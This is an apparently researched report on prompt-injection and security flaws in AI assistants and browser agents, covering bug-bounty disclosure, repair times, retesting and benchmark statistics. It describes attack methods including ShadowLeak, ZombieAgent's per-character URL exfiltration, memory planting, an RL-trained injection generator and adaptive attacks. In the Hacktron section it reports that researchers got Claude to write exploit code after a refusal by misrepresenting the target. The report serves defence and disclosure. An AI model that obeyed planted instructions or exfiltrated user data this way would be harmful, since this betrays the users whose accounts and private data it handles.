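Reusing a published attack saves a tester most of the work. Rehberger reused a picture trick from ChatGPT's website on its Mac app, and Varonis reused its link attack from consumer Copilot on the enterprise search. *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* (TripleHelix, 2026) reports that Radware, the company behind ShadowLeak, extracted user data again despite ChatGPT's protections and also planted lasting instructions in its memory.

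In 2026 Zenity showed that a single phishing link could build and launch a rogue agent inside a company through ChatGPT's agent builder, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June, 11 months after it fixed an earlier one that let a link send a prompt automatically.

Retrying old attacks mostly finds flaws similar to those already known. A failed retry is hard to interpret, because the vendor may have blocked the old wording without removing the weakness.

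### Odd behaviour in ordinary use

Some flaws were found with little searching. Users noticed other people's chat titles in 2023, and Browne needed only Sora's own settings. Soon after Atlas came out, individual users posted their own injections on social media. Fortune describes one that hid a "copy to clipboard" action in web page buttons.

Attackers can also find flaws this way. In June 2026, Willison relayed reports that people had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link them to a new email address. Meta had allowed the bot to skip through the whole account-recovery process, so the attackers needed no hidden text or technical trick.

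A product with millions of users gets this kind of testing for free. But users can't notice an attack that shows nothing odd on the screen, and they may dismiss a strange answer as an ordinary model mistake.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

People can write and test only so many prompt injections. In December 2025, OpenAI described a language model that it had trained to find injections that work against Atlas. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model tried to get Atlas's agent to carry out harmful tasks, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.

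Each search went roughly as follows:

1. The attacking model drafted an injection.
2. A simulator played out what Atlas's agent would do on meeting that text.
3. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacking model revised the draft and tried again, several times, before settling on a final attack.

The record in step 3 is much more useful than a result of "failed". If the agent reads a planted email and dismisses it as suspicious, the attacking model can use the record to identify what caused the suspicion and change it. Outsiders have to guess the cause because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning. Reinforcement learning suits the problem because an attack may need the agent to take many steps, and only the outcome shows whether the early ones were right.

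In OpenAI's published example, the attacking model planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI also reports that the attacking model led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It did not publish the number of attacks, their success rate before or after the update, or any costs, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

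A simulation of the agent doesn't include a real user. In the same post, OpenAI tells users that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, but it doesn't explain what happened to that confirmation in the resignation example. The simulation can't show whether a busy user would read the request or just approve it. It also can't show whether the planted email would have got past a real company's spam filter.

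The simulator models how the agent responds to text, so it is poorly suited to finding mistakes in the rest of the browser. For example, changing the wording of an email would not have revealed the Atlas flaw that exposed privileged browser functions to web pages. The search also depends on the goals that OpenAI sets. If the attacking model stops finding injections, the agent may have become robust, or the attacking model may have stopped generating new kinds of attacks.

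### How researchers used Claude to get into OpenAI

In September 2026 many news outlets reported that researchers had used Claude to hack OpenAI. The primary account is a post by Hacktron AI, a small firm in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The researchers broke in on 25 July by combining two flaws.

The first flaw was in OpenAI's help forum, which runs on software called Discourse. Discourse passed certain image files, including HEIC files, to an outdated copy of the libheif library, so a specially made image could run an attacker's code on the forum's server. The second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, notes that these people included OpenAI employees. One employee's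 Codex account was connected to OpenAI's private code. The researchers had Codex propose a harmless change to that code as proof, and then stopped.

Hacktron's post makes it possible to divide up the work.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing OpenAI's forum as the way in | People |
| Noticing the unusual route for HEIC images | People |
| Finding that the image library lacked security fixes | Claude Opus 4.8, when asked to inspect it |
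| Writing an attack with a standard memory protection switched off | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Making the attack work with the protection on | Claude Opus 5, after Opus 4.8 failed in several sessions |
| Adapting it to a forum that Hacktron rented from Discourse | Claude Opus 5, unattended for about four hours |
| Running the finished script against OpenAI's forum | People |
| Finding the login flaw | People, with no AI contribution described |
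| Taking over the employee's account | People |

Claude refused to write attacks on remote servers until the researchers misrepresented the target. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they were using a version of Claude for qualified security practitioners. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* adds that this version relaxes some restrictions. The case therefore doesn't show how Claude would have responded on an ordinary account.

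OpenAI confirmed the part of the story that concerned its own login. In CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. A token is the digital pass a site receives when someone logs in, so this is consistent with Hacktron's claim that a token issued for the forum gave access to too much else. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw in detail. OpenAI paid $6,500 for the login finding but stressed that its bounty programme excluded testing of the forum, so NDTV Profit's description of the whole breach as part of that programme is misleading.

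OpenAI's published comments don't cover Claude's contribution, and Anthropic declined to comment. The division of work described above therefore relies on the account of Hacktron, which sells AI security testing and benefits from stories about capable AI. Hacktron also reports facts that make AI look less capable, such as the failure of Opus 4.8 and the continued need for skilled human guidance.

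Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argues that headlines gave Claude too much credit because people chose the target and OpenAI's login flaw opened the way to its code. He is right about the login. Hacktron itself writes that a break-in at any service using it would have given the same access. But the researchers still needed a break-in to prove this, and Claude did most of the hardest technical work on that break-in. Claude also had a clear test of success, because the attack code either ran or didn't. Hacktron credits its team with discovering that a forum's login pass could open someone's Codex account, but recognizing this as a flaw required knowing what access the pass was meant to give.

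The often-quoted 72 hours are counted from the first look at the forum's image uploads on 23 July. They exclude the earlier months the team spent studying AI companies and learning how OpenAI's services fit together. Hacktron says the forum attack took a few days of an agent's time and a few hours of human time. Its wider project against software that uses the same image library took three researchers two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI charges. If the researchers worked full-time, that is six months of labour, which would normally cost far more than the AI did.

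Anyone repeating the attack still saves a lot, since adapting it to each new company usually took only a day or two. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI is making old security gaps easier to find, "from bugs buried deep in human-written software to forgotten permissions". The chain that reached OpenAI's code contained one of each.

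## Reporting a flaw, fixing it and checking the fix

OpenAI paid Hacktron for the flaw in its login system but stressed that the forum where the break-in began was outside its bounty programme. A programme's scope determines what the vendor will pay for and usually which tests the vendor has promised not to sue over, so finders have good reason to read it before they test anything. The scope also affects how the vendor handles a report, because a report about model behaviour may be sent to a different team or closed.

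### What the bounty programmes accept

OpenAI runs a security programme and, since 25 March 2026, a public safety programme, and its staff may move reports between them. The safety programme accepts reports of prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is, though it makes sense for screening reports, since staff can't investigate an attack they never see. An injection that works one time in ten doesn't qualify, but an attacker who emails it to 1,000 people whose assistants read it can expect about 100 victims. Before Anthropic added safeguards to its browser agent, it measured an attack success rate of 23.6%, which would also fall below OpenAI's threshold.

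Finders also need more than a handful of attempts to show whether an attack works more than half the time. An attack with a 40% success rate has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, and one with a 60% success rate has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or to return information that anyone could find with a search engine. For some serious harms, OpenAI runs private campaigns that researchers can apply to join, including one on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

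Google and Microsoft make a similar distinction. In October 2025, Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws, offering up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for attacks such as making a Google product act on a victim's account or leak the victim's data. It directed complaints about forbidden content to each product's feedback button. Microsoft's Copilot programme paid between $250 and $30,000 in 2025 and excluded prompt injections that affected only the person typing them.

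Anthropic and 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that buys findings about many companies' models, have paid for jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions about weapons. 0DIN started in 2024 with rewards of up to $15,000. Programmes often change their terms, so a finder should check the current page before starting.

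### Why vendors treat model behaviour separately

When OpenAI started its first bounty programme in April 2023, it said that model safety problems often need substantial research and aren't individual bugs that a programmer can fix directly. Google gave similar reasons in 2025, saying that changing what a model will write takes long-term training and that the feedback button gives the safety team details such as the model's version.

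This reasoning suits jailbreaks better than prompt injections. Nobody can list every rewording of a forbidden request, so blocking one may achieve little. An injection that steals data also needs a way to send the data out of the product, which a programmer can often block. Rehberger had likewise objected when OpenAI closed his memory report as a "Model Safety Issue".

OpenAI partly accepts this view in its 2026 programme. Besides the listed categories, it will consider a flaw that could lead directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Anthropic's offer shows that a bounty can work for jailbreaks if the vendor sets a narrow target. Judges can more easily check whether one method gets the model to answer a fixed list of questions than decide whether a rude reply is a flaw.

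### The shared-link report, day by day

Parameter's report on ChatGPT's shared links, where a preview could pass code into the main page, has an unusually complete set of dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 October | Parameter submits the report through OpenAI's bounty programme |
| 21 October | OpenAI raises the severity from P2 to P1 |
| 26 October | OpenAI's repair is in place |
| 28 October | Parameter publishes |
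| 31 October | MathLive, the library with the faulty keyboard, releases its own repair |
| 2 November | OpenAI announces higher bounties |

P1 is the most serious category. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), OpenAI reproduced both parts of the demonstration, running the attacker's code and stealing from a private chat. It is unclear whether that led to the higher rating.

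The attack was much less convincing at first. Goyal writes that the first working version required the victim to connect or invoke a ChatGPT app that the researchers controlled. The team then put the code in an attached file, but the graph that the attack depended on disappeared when they shared the conversation. The whole attack survived sharing only when they placed both the graph and the code directly in the conversation. If the team had reported the first version, they would have described the same weakness with a far smaller effect, and OpenAI could reasonably have given it a lower rating.

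OpenAI fixed the flaw by making both current versions of its website reject the messages that carried HTML from an untrusted preview into ChatGPT's main page. According to The Hacker News, blocking only YouTube, the approved site that supplied the attack's script, would still have let the preview insert HTML, so an attacker could have looked for another approved site.

Goyal's post, which printed the messages that the attack sent to MathLive, appeared in October, three days before the library itself was fixed, according to Infobae. OpenAI's users were safe by then, but other websites that used MathLive with the old default might not have been. When a flaw is in a shared component, the finder should agree the publication date with the component's maintainers as well as the vendor.

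### What the report was worth

On 31 October, Willison criticised OpenAI's $5,000 payment to Parameter as low for such a serious flaw. Two days later, OpenAI announced new rates that make the payment look even lower.

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws rose more than fourfold on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the developer platform can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. In OpenAI's example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would have earned $6,500 under the old rates and could now earn $51,577.

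Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that bonuses multiply the basic sum. A flaw in a recent feature earns a factor of 1.30 and a high-quality report 1.15. The published totals imply a further 1.15 for researchers at the highest loyalty level:

$30,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ $51,577

The same factors raise the top basic reward, $100,000 for "exceptional" findings, to $171,925. This is the source of the figure in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. It illustrates the largest possible reward, and OpenAI hadn't paid it to anyone when it made the announcement. The $51,577 example also includes every bonus, and a first-time reporter wouldn't receive them all.

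The flaw Parameter reported closely fits OpenAI's one-click example, but Parameter received $1,500 less than the old reward for that example. It may still receive more, because OpenAI promised to pay the difference to anyone whose reward in the previous 30 days would have been higher under the new rates. That period began on 3 October, and Parameter submitted its report on 18 October, so its reward must fall within the period. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI has paid the difference.

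Higher rewards can also attract bad reports. According to Clubic, the widely used open-source data-transfer program curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some written with AI. OpenAI's 15% bonus for a demonstration its engineers can reproduce gives finders a reason to check their claims before submitting them, though OpenAI did not present its new rates as a response to bad reports.

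### How long repairs took

Ten of the flaws in ChatGPT, Copilot and Comet have public dates, precise at least to the month, for both the report and a fix.

| Flaw | Vendor | Reported | Repaired | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT shared link | OpenAI | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 8 days |
| Comet's Reddit comment | Perplexity | 25 July 2025 | 13 August 2025, apparently | 19 days |
| ShadowLeak | OpenAI | June 2025 | August 2025 | About 2 months |
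| ChatGPT link with a prompt | OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 87 days |
| Planted memory in the Mac app | OpenAI | June 2024 | September 2024 | About 3 months |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Reprompt | Microsoft | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| ChatGPT pictures that leaked chats | OpenAI | April 2023 | December 2023, in part | About 8 months |
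| CoSnitch | Microsoft | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bypasses of ChatGPT's link check | OpenAI | October 2024 | Around August 2025 | About 10 months |

The flaw that was fixed fastest didn't depend on the victim's assistant doing anything. OpenAI could make its page reject certain messages and test whether it did. That doesn't explain every difference in repair time, though. CoSnitch relied on an undocumented link setting that a programmer could apparently switch off, yet Microsoft took about eight months to fix it.

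Some of the repair times include failed attempts. The first fix for the prefilled link took only 15 days and the first fix for Comet only two, but neither fully worked.

The median is between three and four months, but these aren't a random sample of repairs, because finders chose which cases to publish and may have favored slow or unusual ones. There are also too few cases to rank the vendors. Microsoft's three fixes each took at least four months, but they were for attacks that Aim or Varonis had developed into full chains, and easier Copilot flaws may have gone unpublished.

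### Reports that vendors rejected

A vendor's first answer is often a short label. "Not reproducible" means the reviewer couldn't make the problem happen. "Not applicable" usually means the reviewer considers it out of scope or harmless. "Duplicate" means someone else reported it first. "Intended behaviour" means the vendor agrees about what happened but doesn't consider it a flaw. Some vendors gave this answer to Zenity's findings about agent tools. Before appealing, a finder should work out what the vendor disputes, since a clearer video won't help if the vendor already agrees about what happened.

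Conventional flaws are easier to classify. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher named Krut made ChatGPT query an internal Microsoft Azure address from which programs obtain credentials. With the token this returned, he could have reached some of the cloud infrastructure OpenAI used. He said OpenAI rated the flaw "high severity" and quickly patched it.

Rehberger's early reports about images that leak data went less well. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* recounts that he first contacted OpenAI in April 2023. On 13 November he reported a custom GPT, built to play tic-tac-toe, that sent the player's conversation to an outside server. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up questions. Rehberger then published, and OpenAI released a partial fix in December. Microsoft had received the same report about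 Bing Chat, the predecessor of Copilot, and blocked the images with a content security policy in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red. Microsoft's quick fix is strong evidence that "Not Applicable" was the wrong answer to the underlying problem.

### The medical data on Bugcrowd

A case published on Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bounty reports, is harder to judge. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT for an ordinary purpose and receiving detailed medical information unrelated to his conversation or files. He concluded that it belonged to another user.

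The first reviewer closed the researcher's first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Bugcrowd marked a second report as a duplicate. After a third, Bugcrowd and OpenAI reopened the case because a broader internal review had validated an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI rated the issue P1, paid $2,000 and marked it resolved.

Uzonyi's text contradicts itself about what OpenAI confirmed. Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI later confirmed that the data was authentic and belonged to a different user, but writes further down that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal or health information. The second version is more credible because OpenAI acknowledged in its message only unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The text still includes a warning that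 OpenAI hasn't approved its publication, so it is probably an earlier draft that Uzonyi only partly revised.

OpenAI therefore confirmed a real flaw, a repair and a payment, but not that Uzonyi saw another person's medical file. A leak between users is plausible, because a harmless invention by the model would be unlikely to get a P1 rating. ChatGPT had also shown people parts of other users' data during the caching failure of March 2023. But Uzonyi had no access to OpenAI's logs, and his two suggested causes, a mix-up in a cache or a search that reached another user's files, remain guesses.

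The case shows how hard it can be to tell leaked data from invented data, a problem that reviewers of ordinary websites rarely face. If a bank's website displays someone else's statement, the statement is almost certainly real. A language model can make up a convincing patient, with a date of birth and a diagnosis, so one report may describe a serious leak while another that looks identical describes a harmless fabrication. Running the same prompt again won't show which is which, because a leak caused by a timing error on a server may never recur.

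Uzonyi proposes that a reviewer with access to the vendor's records should check such a report before anyone closes it. This is a good idea, since only the vendor can compare the output with its own data. He also argues that detailed, consistent personal data should count as a sign of a real leak. That is weaker evidence, because models produce such details easily, but the reviewer can search the records for them.

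The title of Uzonyi's report may not have helped, because it called the problem a prompt injection although, as he acknowledges, no attacker's text was involved. Permiso's first report to OpenAI also had a title that claimed too much, and OpenAI closed both reports as not reproducible. A reviewer could do more with a plain statement of the boundary that failed ("I received what looks like another user's file"), along with the time, the account and the full output, than with a technical label that might be wrong.

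### Attacking the repair

In 2023, OpenAI fixed a web-cache flaw in ChatGPT that had let Nagli collect a victim's login token. Within days, a second researcher, Fathi, got past the fix with a new form of web address, which he found worked on every ChatGPT interface of that type. Kovacs reports that an attacker could have used it to read conversation titles, full chats and account status. Fathi then worked with OpenAI on a complete fix. Neither he nor Nagli received a reward, because OpenAI had no bounty programme yet.

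The picture leak took much longer to fix. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking each picture's address before ChatGPT's website loaded it. Willison (2023) found this "a bit weird" in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, because OpenAI could have blocked all pictures from outside sites. TechRadar reported that ChatGPT still sometimes loaded pictures from arbitrary sites and that the iPhone app had no check. Rehberger's attack on the Mac app the following year used the same gap, so testers should retry old attacks on every version of a product.

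In October 2024, Rehberger reported several ways to bypass the link check to OpenAI. When he returned to the subject in 2025, he was surprised that some of them still worked. One used Microsoft's Azure storage, as Zenity's attack on a connected Drive did. By then, ChatGPT had started placing details of recent conversations in its system prompt, so a planted instruction could steal those too. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger asked OpenAI about progress several times in the month before he published and received no update. He left the exact text of the injection out of his post.

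A fix can also fail because it blocks one form of an attack but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Radware's ShadowLeak attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could search a user's Gmail and the web to write a long report. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to research the inbox, it read the email, collected private details from other messages, and sent them to the attacker by adding them to a web address and opening it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or office network had nothing to detect. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in August.

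The fix stopped the agent from adding data to a URL. Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, got around this by giving the agent a list of complete URLs, one for each character, to open in the order that spelled out the data, so the agent never had to change a URL. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) dates OpenAI's fix for ZombieAgent to December 2025, and Radware published the attack in January 2026.

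OpenAI could have anticipated this, because Tenable's Bing links had worked the same way. Tenable reported that bypass in December 2024, about six months before Radware reported ShadowLeak. A vendor that tested each new fix against every attack it had on record would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the gap.

Retests of prompt injections need many attempts, because the model's responses vary. If attempts are independent, an attack with success rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)²⁰ chance of failing 20 times in a row. Twenty straight failures after a repair therefore rule out only success rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 straight failures. Even then, the result applies only to the wording tested, and Radware succeeded by changing the method.

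Retesting an ordinary software fix can be much shorter. If ChatGPT's page rejects every keyboard message from an outside frame, a tester can confirm this by sending a few messages of different types. The tester still needs to check that OpenAI hasn't left the same listener running on another page or in another app.

Testers should also check for memories planted before the repair, since these could become dangerous again if someone finds another way out.

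### Legal protection for testers

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it doesn't apply in other countries. It is less clear whether "security research" includes testing a model for dangerous or biased answers.

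Many vendors therefore offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the programme's rules. The promise normally covers only systems within the programme's scope, which is one reason Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's forum was risky. It also binds only the vendor that makes it. OpenAI's safety programme requires anyone who tests connectors to follow the terms of any other companies involved. If Nina tests ChatGPT's link to her Gmail account, for example, OpenAI can't give her permission on Google's behalf. A vendor can also suspend a tester's account, which may end the work without a lawsuit.

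Testers can reduce these risks by using only their own accounts, as Parameter did, or by stopping after a harmless proof of the flaw, as Hacktron did. Either practice makes it easier to show that they harmed nobody.

Safe harbour can come with limits on publication. When Uzonyi asked for a disclosure date, OpenAI replied that its analysis was still under way and allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. requilence (2025), a finder who had struggled to get an answer from OpenAI, argued that vendors shouldn't use the rules of a bounty portal to restrict disclosure. In the same post, requilence asked vendors to have a person answer security reports within three to five business days.

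Vendors can fairly ask finders to stay silent while users are exposed, but the case for silence weakens once the flaw is fixed. Parameter waited two days after the repair before disclosing the flaw. An agreed deadline would protect finders better than an open-ended promise of a later date, because the vendor would have to explain any delay. In the Gemini calendar case, Google asked for 90 days, which at least gave Nassi's team a date to plan around.

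### A shared system for reporting AI flaws

A jailbreak or injection that works on one company's model may also work on another's, whereas a software flaw usually affects only one product. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argue that the present system, in which each company collects reports separately, suits AI badly. They propose that people who find flaws use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing. AI companies would accept reports of a wide range of flaws, including those that aren't conventional security problems, and legally protect people who report in good faith. A coordination centre would then pass each report to every company it might affect.

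For BioShocking, LayerX's attack on six AI browsing tools, such a centre could have tracked each maker's response and told users which products were still vulnerable. It couldn't have forced the makers to fix their products, and it would have had to protect its collection of working attacks from theft.

Parts of the proposal now exist. In January 2026 HackerOne, another company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. OpenAI's safety programme accepts some reports that its security programme would refuse. Public monitors such as the OECD's also collect AI incidents, but the OECD's entry on ZombieAgent is an AI-generated summary and can't replace a finder's evidence. No central body appears to pass AI flaw reports between vendors yet, and the finders of the 2026 flaws still contacted each company separately.

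## What testing before release can and cannot show

Outsiders usually report flaws after a product is in public use. Vendors also look for flaws before release, through red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, and by running fixed sets of test attacks. They publish some of the results in a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards at release.

Testers usually report prompt injection results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. A 2% rate could come from a weak attacker who tried once or a skilled one who kept trying for a week, so readers need to know who attacked, how many attempts they had, and whether they faced only the model or the whole product.

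### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it for indirect prompt injection using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack its other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, also tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 contests, in tasks that involved coding, tools or operating a computer. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

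Anthropic also uses a Gray Swan benchmark. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in a separate browser test of 129 scenarios.

| Model | Attacks | What they were tried on | Attempts | Attack success rate |
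|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's | Model | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 from Gray Swan's contests | Model with safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Model in simulated tasks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Model in simulated tasks | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

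Of these tests, Anthropic's browser test is the closest to a test of a product. All of them measure whether planted text can mislead an agent. They don't cover the login system, the preview window or the package store, where researchers found some of the worst flaws of 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks, so the table does not establish that Opus 5 is about four times as robust as Astra. The Japanese news digest TechFeed describes Anthropic's version as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI's attacks may be harder to resist, or the companies may have set up the model differently. Anthropic also helped Gray Swan and two government institutes develop the benchmark on which Claude does best. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a buyer comparing the two products should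 want the same attacks run on both.

High scores are easier to compare by their failure rates. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. Astra resisted 99.79%, so Sol failed about 14 times as often (2.87% against 0.21%). Both models scored 99.99% on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions. Nina's assistant reads strangers' emails, so the indirect score is the relevant one for her.

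OpenAI has also stopped publishing two older tests, one for connectors and one for search and function calls, because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning they scored close to the maximum. But NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors and only 0.910 on function calls, which is nine failures in 100 and not close to the maximum. Astra may have done much better, or some of the remaining test cases may have been faulty, but outsiders can't tell now that OpenAI has dropped the test.

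Comparable figures for Google's Gemini come from tests by others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% for a group of rival models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Gray Swan had chosen especially strong attacks for that test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 29.6% rate on another benchmark, LivePI, in May 2026, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects benchmark results. The different attacks probably explain much of the gap between the two rates.

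### The same model in different settings

Results for a single model can also vary widely with the task. In a coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported in 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. A company that used Opus 4.6 to sort its email through a screen would have learned little about its own risk from the coding result.

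On LivePI, Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate of the five models listed, at 10.7%. But the rate was 100% for all five when the attack came through a group chat, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. Fifteen successes in 15 attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 82%, but all five models were clearly vulnerable to this route.

VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's Shade, a tool that adapts its attacks, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, and that safeguards around the model cut this to 2.09%. Opus 4.8 did far worse in the browser, where Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack it on 129 websites not seen in training. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a later test with the same number of scenarios. That result is strong evidence if red-teamers developed new attacks against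 Opus 5, but much weaker if Anthropic reused attacks they had written against an older model.

### What zero successes prove

As with retests after a repair, a test in which every attack fails sets only an upper limit on the success rate. If the attempts are equally likely to succeed and independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n* for *n* attempts, or about 1% for 300. The limit is about 2.3% for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, if each counts as one independent attempt, and 1.5% for the 200 failed attempts on Opus 4.6 in the coding environment.

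An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | At 1% per attempt | At 0.2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 45% |
| 1,500 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Cutting an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.2% means that the attacker needs, on average, five times as many attempts. That is little extra work for someone who emails thousands of strangers. The cut helps more against an attacker with one target, because the target might notice 1,500 strange emails.

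In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker combining several known techniques had a success rate of about 1% against its browser agent. Anthropic still considered this a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Why attempts aren't independent

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Claude Opus 4.5's results on Gray Swan's strong attacks show how far off the calculations can be.

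| Attempts | Measured | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never succeed in the other 95. The success rate is then 5% whether the attacker tries once or a thousand times. That is reassuring for users in the 95 scenarios, but less so for the vendor, because attackers can look for the five where attacks succeed.

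An average failure rate also doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few attacks. Astra failed on 0.21% of GPT-Red's queries, or about one in 476. That could mean each attack has a one-in-476 chance of working, or that one attack in 476 works every time. The risk is very different in the second case, because whoever finds that attack can use it on every user until OpenAI notices.

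But someone who fails can change methods, as Radware did after OpenAI repaired ShadowLeak. The calculated limit of 1% applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a determined attacker has good reason to try others.

Gray Swan's benchmarks replay attacks that people wrote during earlier contests. Every model receives the same attacks, which allows a fair comparison. But the people who wrote them had not studied how Opus 5 or Astra behaves.

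### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

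The researchers searched for attacks in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to adjust the text. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third kept the most promising attacks, had a language model vary them, and repeated the process. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants. In each method, the result of one attempt shapes the next.

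| Type of defence | How it works | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% for two defences on which fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist known attacks | 96% for a defence that had reported 2%, and 100% for another |
| Filtering | A second model looks for attacks | Over 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
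| Secret knowledge | Runs a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 76% for one defence, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

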